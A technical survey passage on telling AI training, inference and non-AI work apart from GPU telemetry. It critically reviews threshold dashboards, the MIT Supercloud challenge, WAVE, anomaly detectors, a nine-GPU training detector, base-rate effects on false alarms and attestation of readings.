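Cryptocurrency mining repeatedly computes hashes (scrambled summaries of data) until one meets a target. Hashing uses integer arithmetic, which DCGM counts in the same field as FP32 (32-bit floating-point) arithmetic, so a mining job could look like an FP32 simulation.

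Ethash, Ethereum's mining algorithm until the network stopped mining in 2022, was designed to be limited by memory bandwidth. Each attempt reads about 8 KB from random places in a dataset of several gigabytes, so an A100's bandwidth allows at most about 190 million attempts per second. The high DRAM activity would resemble that of decode, but decode also uses the tensor cores. Mining would be steadier than most other work because it needs no user input and has no phases.

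Rendering relies mostly on 32-bit arithmetic. GPUs built for graphics also have units for tracing rays of light, but none of the DCGM fields described earlier measure their activity. The A100 and H100 don't have these units, so studios usually render on other cards. Rendering can still produce tensor activity, because many programs use a small neural network to remove noise from each finished frame. This is technically AI inference, but it is a minor part of the job.

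Video encoding runs mainly on a dedicated circuit outside the SMs, and NVML reports how busy that circuit is separately from GPU utilization. A GPU that only encodes video should therefore be easy to recognize. It is also unlikely to be an A100, since in NVIDIA's example of a partitioned A100, each half has two video decoders and no encoder. Decoder activity is a less useful sign of non-AI work because AI systems that analyze video also need the decoders.

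## Threshold rules, the MIT Supercloud challenge and kernel-level profiles

The simplest way to label a GPU's work is to compare its readings with fixed thresholds. Kempner Institute's *KempnerPulse*, a dashboard for DCGM counters, does this to show which parts of a GPU are busy, since nvidia-smi's single percentage can't. At each refresh it tries twelve rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* lists them:

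| Order | Label | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | Overall score, graphics engine activity and DRAM activity below 5%, and no transfers |
| 2 | Tensor-heavy compute | Tensor activity at least 50%, SM activity at least 60% |
| 3 | Tensor compute | Tensor activity at least 15%, SM activity at least 40% |
| 4 | FP64 / HPC compute | FP64 activity at least 20%, SM activity at least 50% |
| 5 | I/O or data loading | Memory-copy utilization at least 40% or PCIe traffic at least 1 GB/s, and SM activity below 30% |
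| 6 | Memory-bound | DRAM activity at least 50%, SM activity below 50% |
| 7 | Compute-heavy | SM activity at least 80% |
| 8 | Compute-active | SM activity at least 50% |
| 9 | Memory-active | DRAM activity at least 40% |
| 10 | Busy, low SM use | Graphics engine activity at least 40%, SM activity below 25% |
| 11 | Low utilization | Graphics engine, SM and DRAM activity all below 15% |
| 12 | Mixed / moderate | Anything else |

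The overall score in the first rule is a weighted average. By default, SM activity and tensor activity each count for 35%, DRAM activity for 20% and graphics engine activity for 10%.

Rules like these need no labeled examples, and an operator can explain any result by pointing to two or three numbers. But they describe what the hardware is doing, not what the job is for. For example, the Kempner Institute explains "tensor-heavy compute" as "[deep learning] training or large-scale inference", so the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

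The overlap isn't limited to that label. The table below applies the rules to workloads from earlier sections, using measured or expected readings.

| Workload | Likely readings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of long prompts | High tensor activity, SM activity near 100% | Tensor-heavy compute |
| Highly optimized training | Tensor activity above 60% | Tensor-heavy compute |
| Training at the average utilization Pedersen and colleagues measured | Tensor activity of 25–34% | Tensor compute |
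| Decode for 32 requests | Tensor activity of roughly 22–35% | Tensor compute |
| Decode for a few requests | Tensor activity below 15%, SM activity of 60–100%, high DRAM activity | Compute-heavy or compute-active |

So either of the two tensor labels can apply to both training and inference. The last row is also misleading, because the memory-bound rule requires SM activity below 50%. Decode is the standard example of memory-bound work, but its SM activity stays above that threshold, so the dashboard would color a GPU running decode green, for compute-bound.

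The order of the rules also affects the classification, because a materials simulation that does 64-bit arithmetic on tensor cores can match a tensor rule before the program reaches the FP64 rule. The dashboard displays 64-bit tensor instructions where a GPU reports them separately, but according to the Kempner Institute's metrics reference, the classification doesn't use them. Power, clock speed and memory in use don't affect it either.

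Each label depends only on the latest reading, which can cover as little as about 100 milliseconds. A reinforcement-learning run's label might therefore change from "compute-heavy" to "idle" to "tensor-heavy" and back. That sequence would be more informative about the job than any one label, but someone would have to write rules or train a classifier to recognize it.

### The MIT Supercloud challenge

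Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used machine learning instead of hand-written rules in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster with two V100s in each server. Each job trained a neural network with one of 26 known designs, and the task was to identify the design from the telemetry. MIT set a goal of 95% accuracy.

The readings came from a larger collection described in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021). Samsi, Weiss and colleagues ran nvidia-smi every 100 milliseconds on every GPU assigned to a job. For each GPU, the challenge used about 60 seconds of data, or 540 readings of seven signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power draw. Free and used memory add up to nearly the same total on every card, so there are effectively about six signals.

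One window contains 540 × 7 = 3,780 numbers, many of them almost identical to their neighbors. Tang and colleagues reduced them to 28. If M is the table of readings, with one row per moment and one column per signal, they calculated

MᵀM

This is a 7 by 7 table. Each entry is the product of two signals at each moment, summed over all 540 moments. The order of the two signals doesn't matter, so only 28 entries are distinct. Seven pair a signal with itself and 21 pair two different signals.

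Tang and colleagues call these numbers variances and covariances, which measure how much a signal varies and how closely two signals vary together. But the formula as they give it doesn't subtract each window's own average, so an entry also depends on how high the signals were:

entry = 540 × (covariance of the two signals + product of their averages)

The researchers first put all signals on a common scale, on which 0 is presumably the average over all jobs. The entry for power with itself is 540 both for a job that holds its power at +1 for the whole minute and for one whose power alternates evenly between +1 and −1, so the classifier would need the other 27 numbers to tell them apart.

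Shuffling the 540 readings would leave all 28 numbers unchanged, so a classifier that uses them has no information about how long a training step takes or which phase comes first, but it still did well. The table gives the percentage of test windows that three methods labeled correctly. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, and an LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order.

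| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on the 28 numbers | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest on a general compression of all 3,780 | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| LSTM on the full sequence | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

Always guessing the most common design would be right for about 7% of jobs, so all these results are far above chance. The LSTM had the full order of events but did no better in the middle minute. The order may still be useful, because Tang and colleagues suspected their neural networks of overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

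The first minute is the hardest to classify, probably because many jobs begin by loading and preparing data in the same way. The random forest's error rate was 18% for that minute, compared with 7% in the middle of a job. A provider would label new jobs more accurately by waiting a few minutes.

The overall percentages don't show how unevenly the jobs were split between designs. Nine versions of U-Net, a network that outlines objects in images, made up 42% of the jobs. Four kinds of graph network, which process data such as molecules, made up less than 4%. If every job contributed equally to the test, a classifier could get all the graph networks wrong and still score above 95%.

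In a separate test with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, the most useful features included the variances of GPU utilization and power draw. Power variance may be less useful on an H100, because its default power reading smooths out much of the variation that a V100's reading shows. XGBoost's top feature was reportedly the covariance of GPU and CPU utilization, but the challenge files contain no CPU data, so "CPU utilization" is probably a mistake for the GPU's memory utilization.

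### Whether the 93% would hold for new jobs

Many jobs used several GPUs, and each GPU produced its own series of readings. The first-minute files contain 18,238 series, more than five per job on average. Of these, 80% are for training the classifier and 20% are for testing it. Tang and colleagues don't state whether they kept all the series from a job in the same set.

If they split the individual series at random, most of the test wasn't on new jobs. For a job with five GPUs, the chance that a given test series had at least one companion in the training data would be

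1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

For a job with two GPUs, it would be 80%. GPUs that train copies of the same model do nearly the same work at the same moment, so the classifier could have recognized the job instead of the network design. The 93% would then be too high for a job it had never seen. The released files contain readings and labels but no job numbers, so they can't be used to check this. The full dataset has anonymized job numbers, so it should be possible to repeat the test without splitting any job's data between training and testing.

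The challenge didn't test whether a classifier can tell training from inference, the distinction that matters most for policy, because all the labeled jobs were training. Samsi and colleagues planned to add inference later. The classifier would have to label a chatbot server as one of the 26 networks being trained, since it has no other possible answer. Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as evidence that telemetry can distinguish AI from other computing, but the labeled data contained only AI jobs. The challenge is better evidence for the narrower claim that a minute of basic readings contains a lot of detail about what is being trained.

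### WAVE and per-kernel counters

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring system based on per-kernel profiling with Nsight Compute. Rahman and Tajdari say the system identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters and distinguishes between families of these workloads.

The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a different task, checking a claim about a model's size. For cloud inference, the claim is that the model is at least a certain size, presumably because a provider could save money by secretly serving a smaller model than customers pay for.

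The check works because a model's dimensions determine how much data its kernels have to load. At the start of each attention layer, a standard transformer multiplies its activations by three square matrices. If each token is represented by 4,096 numbers and each weight takes two bytes, the three matrices occupy

3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 101 MB

At a width of 2,048, they occupy 25 MB. A program that secretly ran the narrower model would load about a quarter of the expected data in those kernels, and the number of repetitions would show how many layers it had.

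WAVE then searches for a model that fits the counters but violates the claim, and rejects the claim if it finds one. The repository's tests use versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. Half the tests set the claimed minimum at 75% of the actual size, which makes the claim true, so the search should find nothing, while the rest set it at 125%, which makes the claim false, so the search should find a model.

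A second set of tests checks claims that a model is no larger than a stated size, which would matter under a rule that caps model size. In these tests, the operator tries to make a model look smaller by splitting its matrix multiplications into smaller ones. The repository covers only 14 cases, with a width of 1,024, a quarter of the width in the example above. These cases are too few and too small to show how well the method would work on a frontier model.

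Given these tests, the 87–93% may be the share of size claims that WAVE judged correctly, not the share of workloads it named correctly. Either way, it doesn't measure how well WAVE distinguishes training from inference. Per-kernel profiles should be very good for that, since the backward pass and the optimizer update would appear as separate kernels, but the repository doesn't include a test of it.

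### Detecting unusual work without labels

KempnerPulse, the MIT classifiers and WAVE all require someone to define in advance what to detect. Anomaly detectors instead learn what is normal for a machine and flag departures from it. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) explains that these detectors are common on research clusters because operators rarely have labeled examples of failures.

In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) built a detector called Unveil to find hidden slowdowns in AI jobs. They started with about 700 metrics per server, including processor load, network errors and GPU power, and dropped near-duplicates, leaving about 400. Unveil samples these every 100 milliseconds and summarizes them in overlapping three-second windows. It flags a window if it is unusual on at least two of three tests.

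The z-score test measures how many standard deviations a value is from its previous average. Mahalanobis distance does something similar for all the values at once, accounting for the way some normally rise and fall together. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random points and treats a window as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

Combining several readings can reveal activity that no single reading would. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a program on an L40S that only copied data between the GPU and its host. Detecting it required both power below the normal idle level and raised PCIe traffic.

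Chen and colleagues deliberately caused four kinds of fault, such as limiting the GPU's power, and compared different ways of combining the tests. When any one test was enough to flag a window, Unveil flagged 81% of the windows that showed the fault's expected signature, but only 6% of all flagged windows had that signature. With the two-out-of-three rule, the figures were 51% and 40%. These aren't true accuracy rates, because the researchers had no independent record of which windows the faults had affected.

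For policy purposes, the main aim would be to detect a server that switches from inference to training. Unveil isn't designed to catch that. It compares each window with all the earlier ones in the same run, so a new kind of work gradually comes to count as normal, and training counts as normal from the start if the job begins with it. In a fine-tuning run, only 1% of the flagged windows coincided with a change of phase. This figure doesn't show how many phase changes Unveil missed, because it is a share of the flagged windows.

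A detector of this kind also can't identify the anomalies it finds without help. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* notes that it is hard to tell whether an anomaly precedes a real problem or reflects a different workload. Unveil compares the three most unusual kinds of reading with a library of known faults, so it still needs labeled examples. The library stores descriptions such as "variance in GPU power" rather than exact values. Chen and colleagues built it on V100s and then recognized all four faults on L40S GPUs, with one misidentification. Such descriptions may transfer between chips better than numerical thresholds do, though the evidence concerns faults and not types of workload.

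Chen and colleagues present Unveil as suitable for clouds where the operator can't see inside the customer's system. But Unveil gets its GPU readings from nvidia-smi, and the test jobs ran in containers that share the host's driver. If the GPU were passed through to a virtual machine, the provider would have to install an agent in that machine or do without those readings.

### The price of detail

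Chen and colleagues also measured the overhead of monitoring while fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion weights. Unveil slowed the job by about 1%, compared with 5% for PyProf, a profiler for AI programs, and 9% for Nsight Systems, which records when each kernel runs. The profilers and a similar tracing tool produced up to 2,482 GB of data a day, while Unveil produced 6 GB.

WAVE has far higher overhead, the 1,200–5,300% that Rahman and Tajdari cite. This overhead comes from measuring every kernel separately rather than from reading the counters, which XPerf did with almost no effect on decode. The hardware can't count everything at once, so Nsight Compute often runs the same kernel several times and restores memory before each repetition.

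A provider could reduce the slowdown by profiling only a sample of steps. If only the profiled steps ran slower, the provider could keep the total slowdown to 2% by profiling between one step in 600 and one in 2,650. For Llama-3-8B on the H100 NVL, that is one decode step every 3 to 14 seconds, enough to check repeatedly which model is running. But DCGM has to pause during each profile, and a customer who noticed the sudden slowdown could tell when the provider was profiling.

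*ShadowScope* (2025) proposes moving the checking onto the chip. Each SM would count events during a kernel, and a small validator on the GPU would compare the counts with a stored profile of how that kernel normally behaves. If they didn't match, the validator could stop the kernel and alert the host. This would avoid most of the delay, but it requires new hardware and a reference profile for every approved kernel, so an AI developer who rewrites kernels every week would also need new profiles every week.

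## A training detector tested on nine GPU models

In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari recorded training, inference and non-AI work using only NVML's basic readings, and built a classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model. It labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. Their method doesn't need a profiler like WAVE's, which slows the GPU many times over, and their data includes inference, which the MIT challenge lacked. The classifier's performance in a real data center would depend on how closely the recorded jobs resemble the ones that run there, and on how common training is among the monitored GPUs.

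### The recorded runs

The researchers read the nine NVML signals once a second during 1,404 runs, on machines with one to eight GPUs.

| Kind of work | Runs | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, small language models such as GPT-2, LoRA, and models of 7 to 70 billion weights that span several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like something else |
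| Inference | 352 | 264 language-model runs, plus image classification, speech recognition and image generation |
| Non-AI work | 185 | 65 scientific, 36 mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle GPUs and 14 others |

The non-AI runs include mining, rendering and video processing, which the Perlmutter studies didn't report on, but the paper gives no separate error rate for these workloads. Almost a fifth of the non-AI runs are idle GPUs, which should be the easiest to recognize.

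The runs averaged less than three minutes each, about 65 hours in total, whereas training a large model takes weeks. A window from such a short run is much more likely to include the start of the job, when the program loads its model into memory. Infrequent events are mostly missing. Solar Open's checkpoints, for example, usually came more than two hours apart.

### From readings to features

A 30-second window contains 270 numbers, 30 for each of the nine signals. Rahman and Tajdari turn them into 166 features:

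| Features | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic statistics | 117 | 13 for each signal, such as its average, highest value and standard deviation |
| Autocorrelation | 15 | Whether utilization, power and memory in use repeat after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds |
| Others | 34 | For example, power relative to utilization, the trend in memory use, cycles in power and the share of time spent idle |

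Shuffling the readings within a window would not change the 117 basic statistics or the 28 numbers in the MIT challenge. Information about the order of events has to come from the detector's other features.

Autocorrelation measures how well a signal matches a copy of itself shifted by a certain delay. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together, −1 if one always rises when the other falls, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For a smooth and perfectly regular cycle of length T seconds, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

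cos(2πk / T)

| Cycle length | 1 s | 2 s | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 s | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 s | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| No regular pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cycle length gives a different row of values. Even the three-second cycle, which doesn't line up with its copy at any of these delays, looks different from an irregular signal. Real windows give rougher values, especially at the 20-second delay, where a 30-second window has only ten pairs of readings.

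### Why the second stage ignores absolute levels

Rahman and Tajdari propose deploying a two-stage detector that uses a random forest at each stage. The first stage uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI. If it is, the second stage decides whether it is training or inference, without using features that describe absolute levels, such as average power or peak memory use.

One reason for leaving these out is that a level may reflect the size of the model or the GPU rather than the type of work. Training a model with 1 billion weights takes at least 16 GB if the weights, the gradients and Adam's two running averages are all 32-bit numbers. Serving a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each also takes 16 GB. A classifier that had seen only one of these workloads could learn to associate 16 GB with that type of work. Levels are also relatively easy to fake.

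The second stage relies instead on the shape of the signal over time. One useful measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. A small GPU that alternates between 150 and 250 watts has a coefficient of 0.25, and so does a large one that alternates between 450 and 750 watts.

The separation from absolute levels may be incomplete. The paper's list of excluded features doesn't include the standard deviation, which is 50 watts for the small GPU in this example and 150 watts for the large one. Rahman and Tajdari also added a feature for cumulative energy. Over a window of fixed length, energy is average power multiplied by time, so this feature would bring back the level they meant to remove. They don't specify whether the second stage uses it.

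A single classifier with three possible answers would have a different weakness. Suppose it gives a window a 40% chance of being non-AI work, a 35% chance of being training and a 25% chance of being inference. It would choose non-AI work, even though the window has a 60% chance of being AI. The two-stage detector would first choose AI and then training, because training makes up 35/60, or 58%, of the AI probability. It would therefore raise an alarm when the overall chance of training is 35%. This suits a regulator who wants to miss as little training as possible, but it adds false alarms.

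### Accuracy on new runs and new workloads

For 30-second windows, the main results were:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows with the right label | 98.21% |
| Recall | Share of training windows labeled as training | 98.90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-training windows labeled as training | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that were correct | 97.39% |

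These figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, including the disguised training. The classifier had usually learned from other examples of the same disguises. When Rahman and Tajdari left a disguise out of those examples, the detection rate stayed high for most disguises but fell below half for the hardest.

The figures also appear to describe a single forest, not the two-stage detector. The same 98.21% appears in the paper's comparison of four methods, which the researchers describe as using all 166 features, and the paper has no separate accuracy figure for the two-stage version. In that comparison, XGBoost scored 98.14%, and a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between categories, scored 96.2%. Logistic regression, which only adds up the features with fixed weights, scored 89.8%. Its lower score suggests that combinations of features matter. For example, varying power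 might mean one thing when memory use is constant and another when it is rising.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group, so the classifier was always tested on runs it hadn't seen. In the MIT work, data from one job could be in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the results.

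However, different runs of the same workload could still be in both the training and test data. There were about 150 workloads, with roughly nine runs of each. For a workload with nine runs, the chance that a given test run had no other run of that workload in the training data is about 0.2⁸, or one in 390,000. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to this kind of testing, recommends splitting data by patient, device or whatever else makes records resemble each other. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), which deals with flight data from small drones, explains that test data should resemble the cases the model will face later. For a cloud provider, these would include programs that nobody had recorded before.

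In a second test, Rahman and Tajdari held back one ordinary workload at a time, trained a classifier on all the other ordinary workloads, and tested it on the missing one. The average accuracy was 97.6%, so most of the classifier's performance doesn't depend on having seen the same program before. Gargiulo and Kulp found something similar using power measurements from an external probe. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen.

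The average error of 2.4% could still include some complete failures. With about 90 ordinary workloads, the classifier would get that average if it were entirely wrong on about two of them and made no errors on the rest. The paper doesn't break the average down. Holding back one workload also leaves similar ones among the examples the classifier learns from, since the collection includes Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes. A harder test would hold back a whole category, such as all rendering or all image generation.

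### Moving to another GPU model

A provider would want to use the detector on new GPUs without recording hundreds of labeled runs on each. Rahman and Tajdari first trained a classifier on each GPU model and tested it on each of the others. Classifiers trained on one data-center GPU and tested on another were always more than 90% accurate. But classifiers trained on one of the three consumer GPUs often scored below 50%, worse than chance, on data-center GPUs.

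Relying on absolute levels is a likely cause. A classifier trained on the laptop GPU, which has 6 GB of memory, might learn that jobs using more than 4 GB are usually training. On an H200 with 141 GB, nearly every language model would exceed that. Examples from several GPUs make such a rule less useful, so the classifier has to learn patterns that hold on all of them.

The researchers then trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth:

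| GPU | Memory | Trained on the same GPU model | Trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | 6 GB | 95.14% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 99.93% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 97.57% | 100% |
| A100 | 40 GB | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | 80 GB | 100% | 100% |
| H100 | 80 GB | 99.43% | 100% |
| H100 NVL | 94 GB | 99.52% | 100% |
| H200 | 141 GB | 99.73% | 100% |
| B200 | 192 GB | 99.55% | 99.80% |

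Surprisingly, the classifier never did worse on an unfamiliar GPU than on a familiar one, probably in part because eight GPUs provide far more examples than one. It may also have helped that the researchers ran many of the same workloads on several GPUs, so the classifier had already seen those programs on other chips. The study has no results for unfamiliar programs on an unfamiliar chip, which a provider would face if it rented a new GPU model to new customers.

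The test is still good evidence that differences between NVIDIA GPUs are manageable if the training examples come from a varied set of GPUs. It is more encouraging than the single-GPU results and more relevant, because a regulator or large provider would have no reason to train its detector on just one laptop.

### Why arithmetic intensity isn't enough

A much simpler detector would flag any GPU whose arithmetic intensity is in the range typical of training. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 NVL, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within that range.

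The largest group was 115 prefill configurations using versions of GPT-2. In 32-bit arithmetic, their intensity almost exactly matched that of training. ResNet-type image classifiers entered the range when batches were large enough, and vision transformers could enter it with only one image at a time. Decode stayed outside the range because reading the KV cache kept it memory-bound.

The match between prefill and training follows from the mathematics. The two multiplications per layer in the backward pass involve matrices of the same sizes as the one in the forward pass, only in different roles. If the layer multiplies an M by K matrix of activations by a K by N matrix of weights, in two-byte numbers, and each matrix crosses the memory connection once, all three multiplications have an arithmetic intensity of

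M × K × N / (M × K + K × N + M × N) FLOP per byte

The result is the same whether the rows come from a user's prompt or from training text, so no threshold can separate the two.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and compared them with training in 32-bit arithmetic, while large models now mostly train in shorter formats. The 35.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often such a rule would be wrong in a data center. Applying the rule would also require hardware counters, because NVML doesn't measure arithmetic intensity.

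Total energy has a similar limitation. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, but the readings don't show how many tokens the GPU processed. An inference server that processes three times as many tokens as a training job could use the same amount of energy.

Training and serving should differ in the order of events, because training repeats the same step for hours while the load on a server varies with user demand. In principle, features that describe change over time can therefore separate jobs with identical averages.

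The study's results for different window lengths leave some doubt about whether the detector relies mainly on repeating patterns over time. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows, 98.81% with 10-second windows, and between 98.2% and 99.0% for lengths from 15 seconds to two minutes. A 5-second window contains only five readings, which are too few to calculate an autocorrelation at delays of 5 seconds or more and can hardly show a repeating cycle. Accuracy barely changes without that information, so the classifier may be relying mainly on power and memory levels, which could be specific to the recorded workloads. Testing it with the levels alone, and then with the time patterns alone, would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

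Some features also require information from outside the current window. One is the change in memory use during a job's first 30 seconds, which a detector can calculate only with the job's start time. On a managed cluster, the job scheduler records this time. A provider that rents out whole virtual machines might know only when each machine started, and the customer could then run many jobs on it.

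### How many alarms would be correct

In the study, 97% of alarms were correct, partly because training was so common. The precision, recall and false-positive rate together imply that about 54% of the windows were training. If training were rarer, the same detector would raise fewer correct alarms and more false ones. If t is the share of windows that are training, the share of correct alarms is

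recall × t / (recall × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t))

If 1% of windows come from training, then 10,000 windows include 100 training windows, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or 303. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about 25%, are correct.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
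|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for computer break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor. Here too, at a training share of 1%, even perfect recall would barely raise the share of correct alarms above 25%. To make 90% of them correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, which is 28 times lower than in the study.

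The applicable row of the table depends on which GPUs the detector monitors. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, analyzed six months of records from 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba. High-priority training and high-priority offline inference together accounted for about 33% of the estimated power used by jobs. Low-priority jobs of all kinds accounted for another 20%, so training could have used up to about half. Training probably isn't rare on a fleet like that, so most alarms would be correct.

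But most of those alarms would involve ordinary customers who have no reason to hide their training. A regulator would be more interested in GPUs that customers have declared to be serving models. Training should be very rare on those GPUs if most customers are honest, so the upper rows of the table apply.

A provider can reduce false alarms, with some loss of recall, by raising the probability threshold above which the classifier labels a window as training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that providers set this threshold higher than regulators do, but they don't report the recall at a false-positive rate as low as 0.11%.

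The probability itself also needs correcting. The researchers weighted their examples so that training and non-training counted equally, which means that the classifier in effect assumes a 50% share. If it gives a window a 90% probability, the odds are 9 to 1. At a true share of 1%, they become

9 × (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.09

This corresponds to a probability of about 8%. A provider that investigated every customer with a score of 90% would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

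### Combining many windows

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious windows. A GPU that never trains has 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 88 of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a rule that raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows look suspicious. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 3.06% for one window to 0.027% for a group of five. At a training share of 1%, about 97% of alarms would then be correct.

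Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a program that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next. The 3.06% could mean that every workload occasionally causes a false alarm, or that about two of the nearly 60 non-training workloads cause one in every window. The rule would work well in the first case but not at all in the second, where customers running those two workloads would trigger alarms all day.

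Kimpson found an example of the second case when he applied two forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's study to new recordings of prefill. These forests have the same two-stage design but use measurements of electric current. One labeled 2.4% of the windows as training. The other, which had learned from additional examples of disguised training, labeled 100% of them that way. The choice of examples can therefore determine whether a particular server never triggers an alarm or always does.

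A provider would need to know how often the detector wrongly flags a whole job or day of work. Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate of their detector, which looks for training in simulated data-center power, at 0.1% for a full day of observation. That is far stricter than 0.1% per window. Rahman and Tajdari report error rates only per window. Their recordings average less than three minutes, so they couldn't have measured a daily rate directly.

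### Inconsistencies in the paper

Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. The text lists 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, for a total of 152. A table in the same paper lists 16 non-AI workloads, for a total of 149, and the description of the data collection gives a total of 162. For the B200, the accuracy of the classifier trained on the other eight GPUs is 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in the table. In the main results, the reported accuracy is 98.2%, but the reported recall, precision and false-positive rate imply 98.0%. Averaging over the five test groups could explain that last difference.

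The description of the tests is also inconsistent. Rahman and Tajdari write that the pooled classifier is 100% accurate on new, undisguised workloads, but the average accuracy on held-out workloads was 97.6%. The 100% seems to refer to new runs of familiar workloads. None of these discrepancies is large enough to change the main finding. The researchers have released the workloads' source code, so others can repeat the experiments.

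A more important problem is that the detector's nine inputs include neither NVLink traffic nor tensor-core use. According to the paper, the detector learned to recognize the NVLink traffic that large models produce when GPUs exchange weights and gradients, and its first stage relies partly on sustained tensor-core use. It may have picked up indirect effects instead, such as a drop in power while the GPUs wait for each other. If so, the results show that NVML data contains useful traces of these activities, but not that the detector can observe them directly.

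### Work that the tests left out

All the runs used single machines with at most eight GPUs, while the policy proposals mostly concern training on thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain easy to recognize because they need so much communication. That is plausible, since traffic between servers should appear in the PCIe readings. But some GPUs in a large run do different work from others, and nobody has tested the detector on them.

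The inference runs are probably less varied than real serving. The researchers list multi-user serving, data processing and predictive analytics as gaps in their collection. Large batches, mixed rounds and a full cache can make a busy server look more like training, and a GPU that only does prefill is the hardest to tell apart from it. The false-positive rate for a busy commercial service may therefore be higher than 3.06%, and this is the kind of customer a provider would least want to accuse wrongly.

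Among the training runs, the main omission is reinforcement learning, in which many windows may contain nothing but decode.

Rahman and Tajdari leave sampling rates other than one reading per second to future work. At Nebius's default dashboard setting of one reading every 15 seconds, a 30-second window would contain only two readings. Those would still give meaningful averages, but they would be too few for most of the features that describe change over time.

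All the results also depend on the readings being genuine. A power meter on one desktop computer broadly confirmed NVML's power figures. However, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the Manifund description of Rahman's follow-up project, acknowledges that software on the monitored machine could falsify the telemetry.

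## Checking workloads without trusting the GPU's own readings

A GPU's counter readings pass through firmware, a driver and a monitoring program, and whoever controls that software could change them. This is a small problem for a provider that runs the driver itself, but a serious one when the customer controls the driver, as on most virtual machines and bare-metal rentals, or when a regulator is checking a company that owns its data center. The regulator can either require hardware that protects the readings or take its own measurements.

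### What would make a reading trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a real deployment of their training detector would need:

| Requirement | What it would guarantee | What NVIDIA GPUs offer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected read path | The monitor receives the values that the hardware recorded | Signed firmware, but an ordinary driver delivers the readings |
| Signed telemetry | The readings come from this GPU and are current | A built-in key that signs reports about firmware and configuration |
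| Verified monitoring software | The agent and classifier are the approved versions | Proof of the software that a confidential virtual machine loaded at launch |

The verifier would send a new random number with each request, and the GPU would include that number in its signed reply. Without the number, an old reading could be passed off as current, because its signature would still be valid.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already do some of this. They start only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and they block changes to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. For attestation, they also produce a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that each GPU derives its signing key from a secret built into the chip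 and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware should produce a different key and fail the check.

But attestation only establishes which software the GPU is running, not what work it has done. A GPU that trained a model for a month could produce the same report as one that sat idle. In NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, an agent streams DCGM readings separately from attestation. Once a day or on request, the GPU signs evidence about its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA verifies it. NVIDIA doesn't describe any signature on the counter readings. The service supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper.

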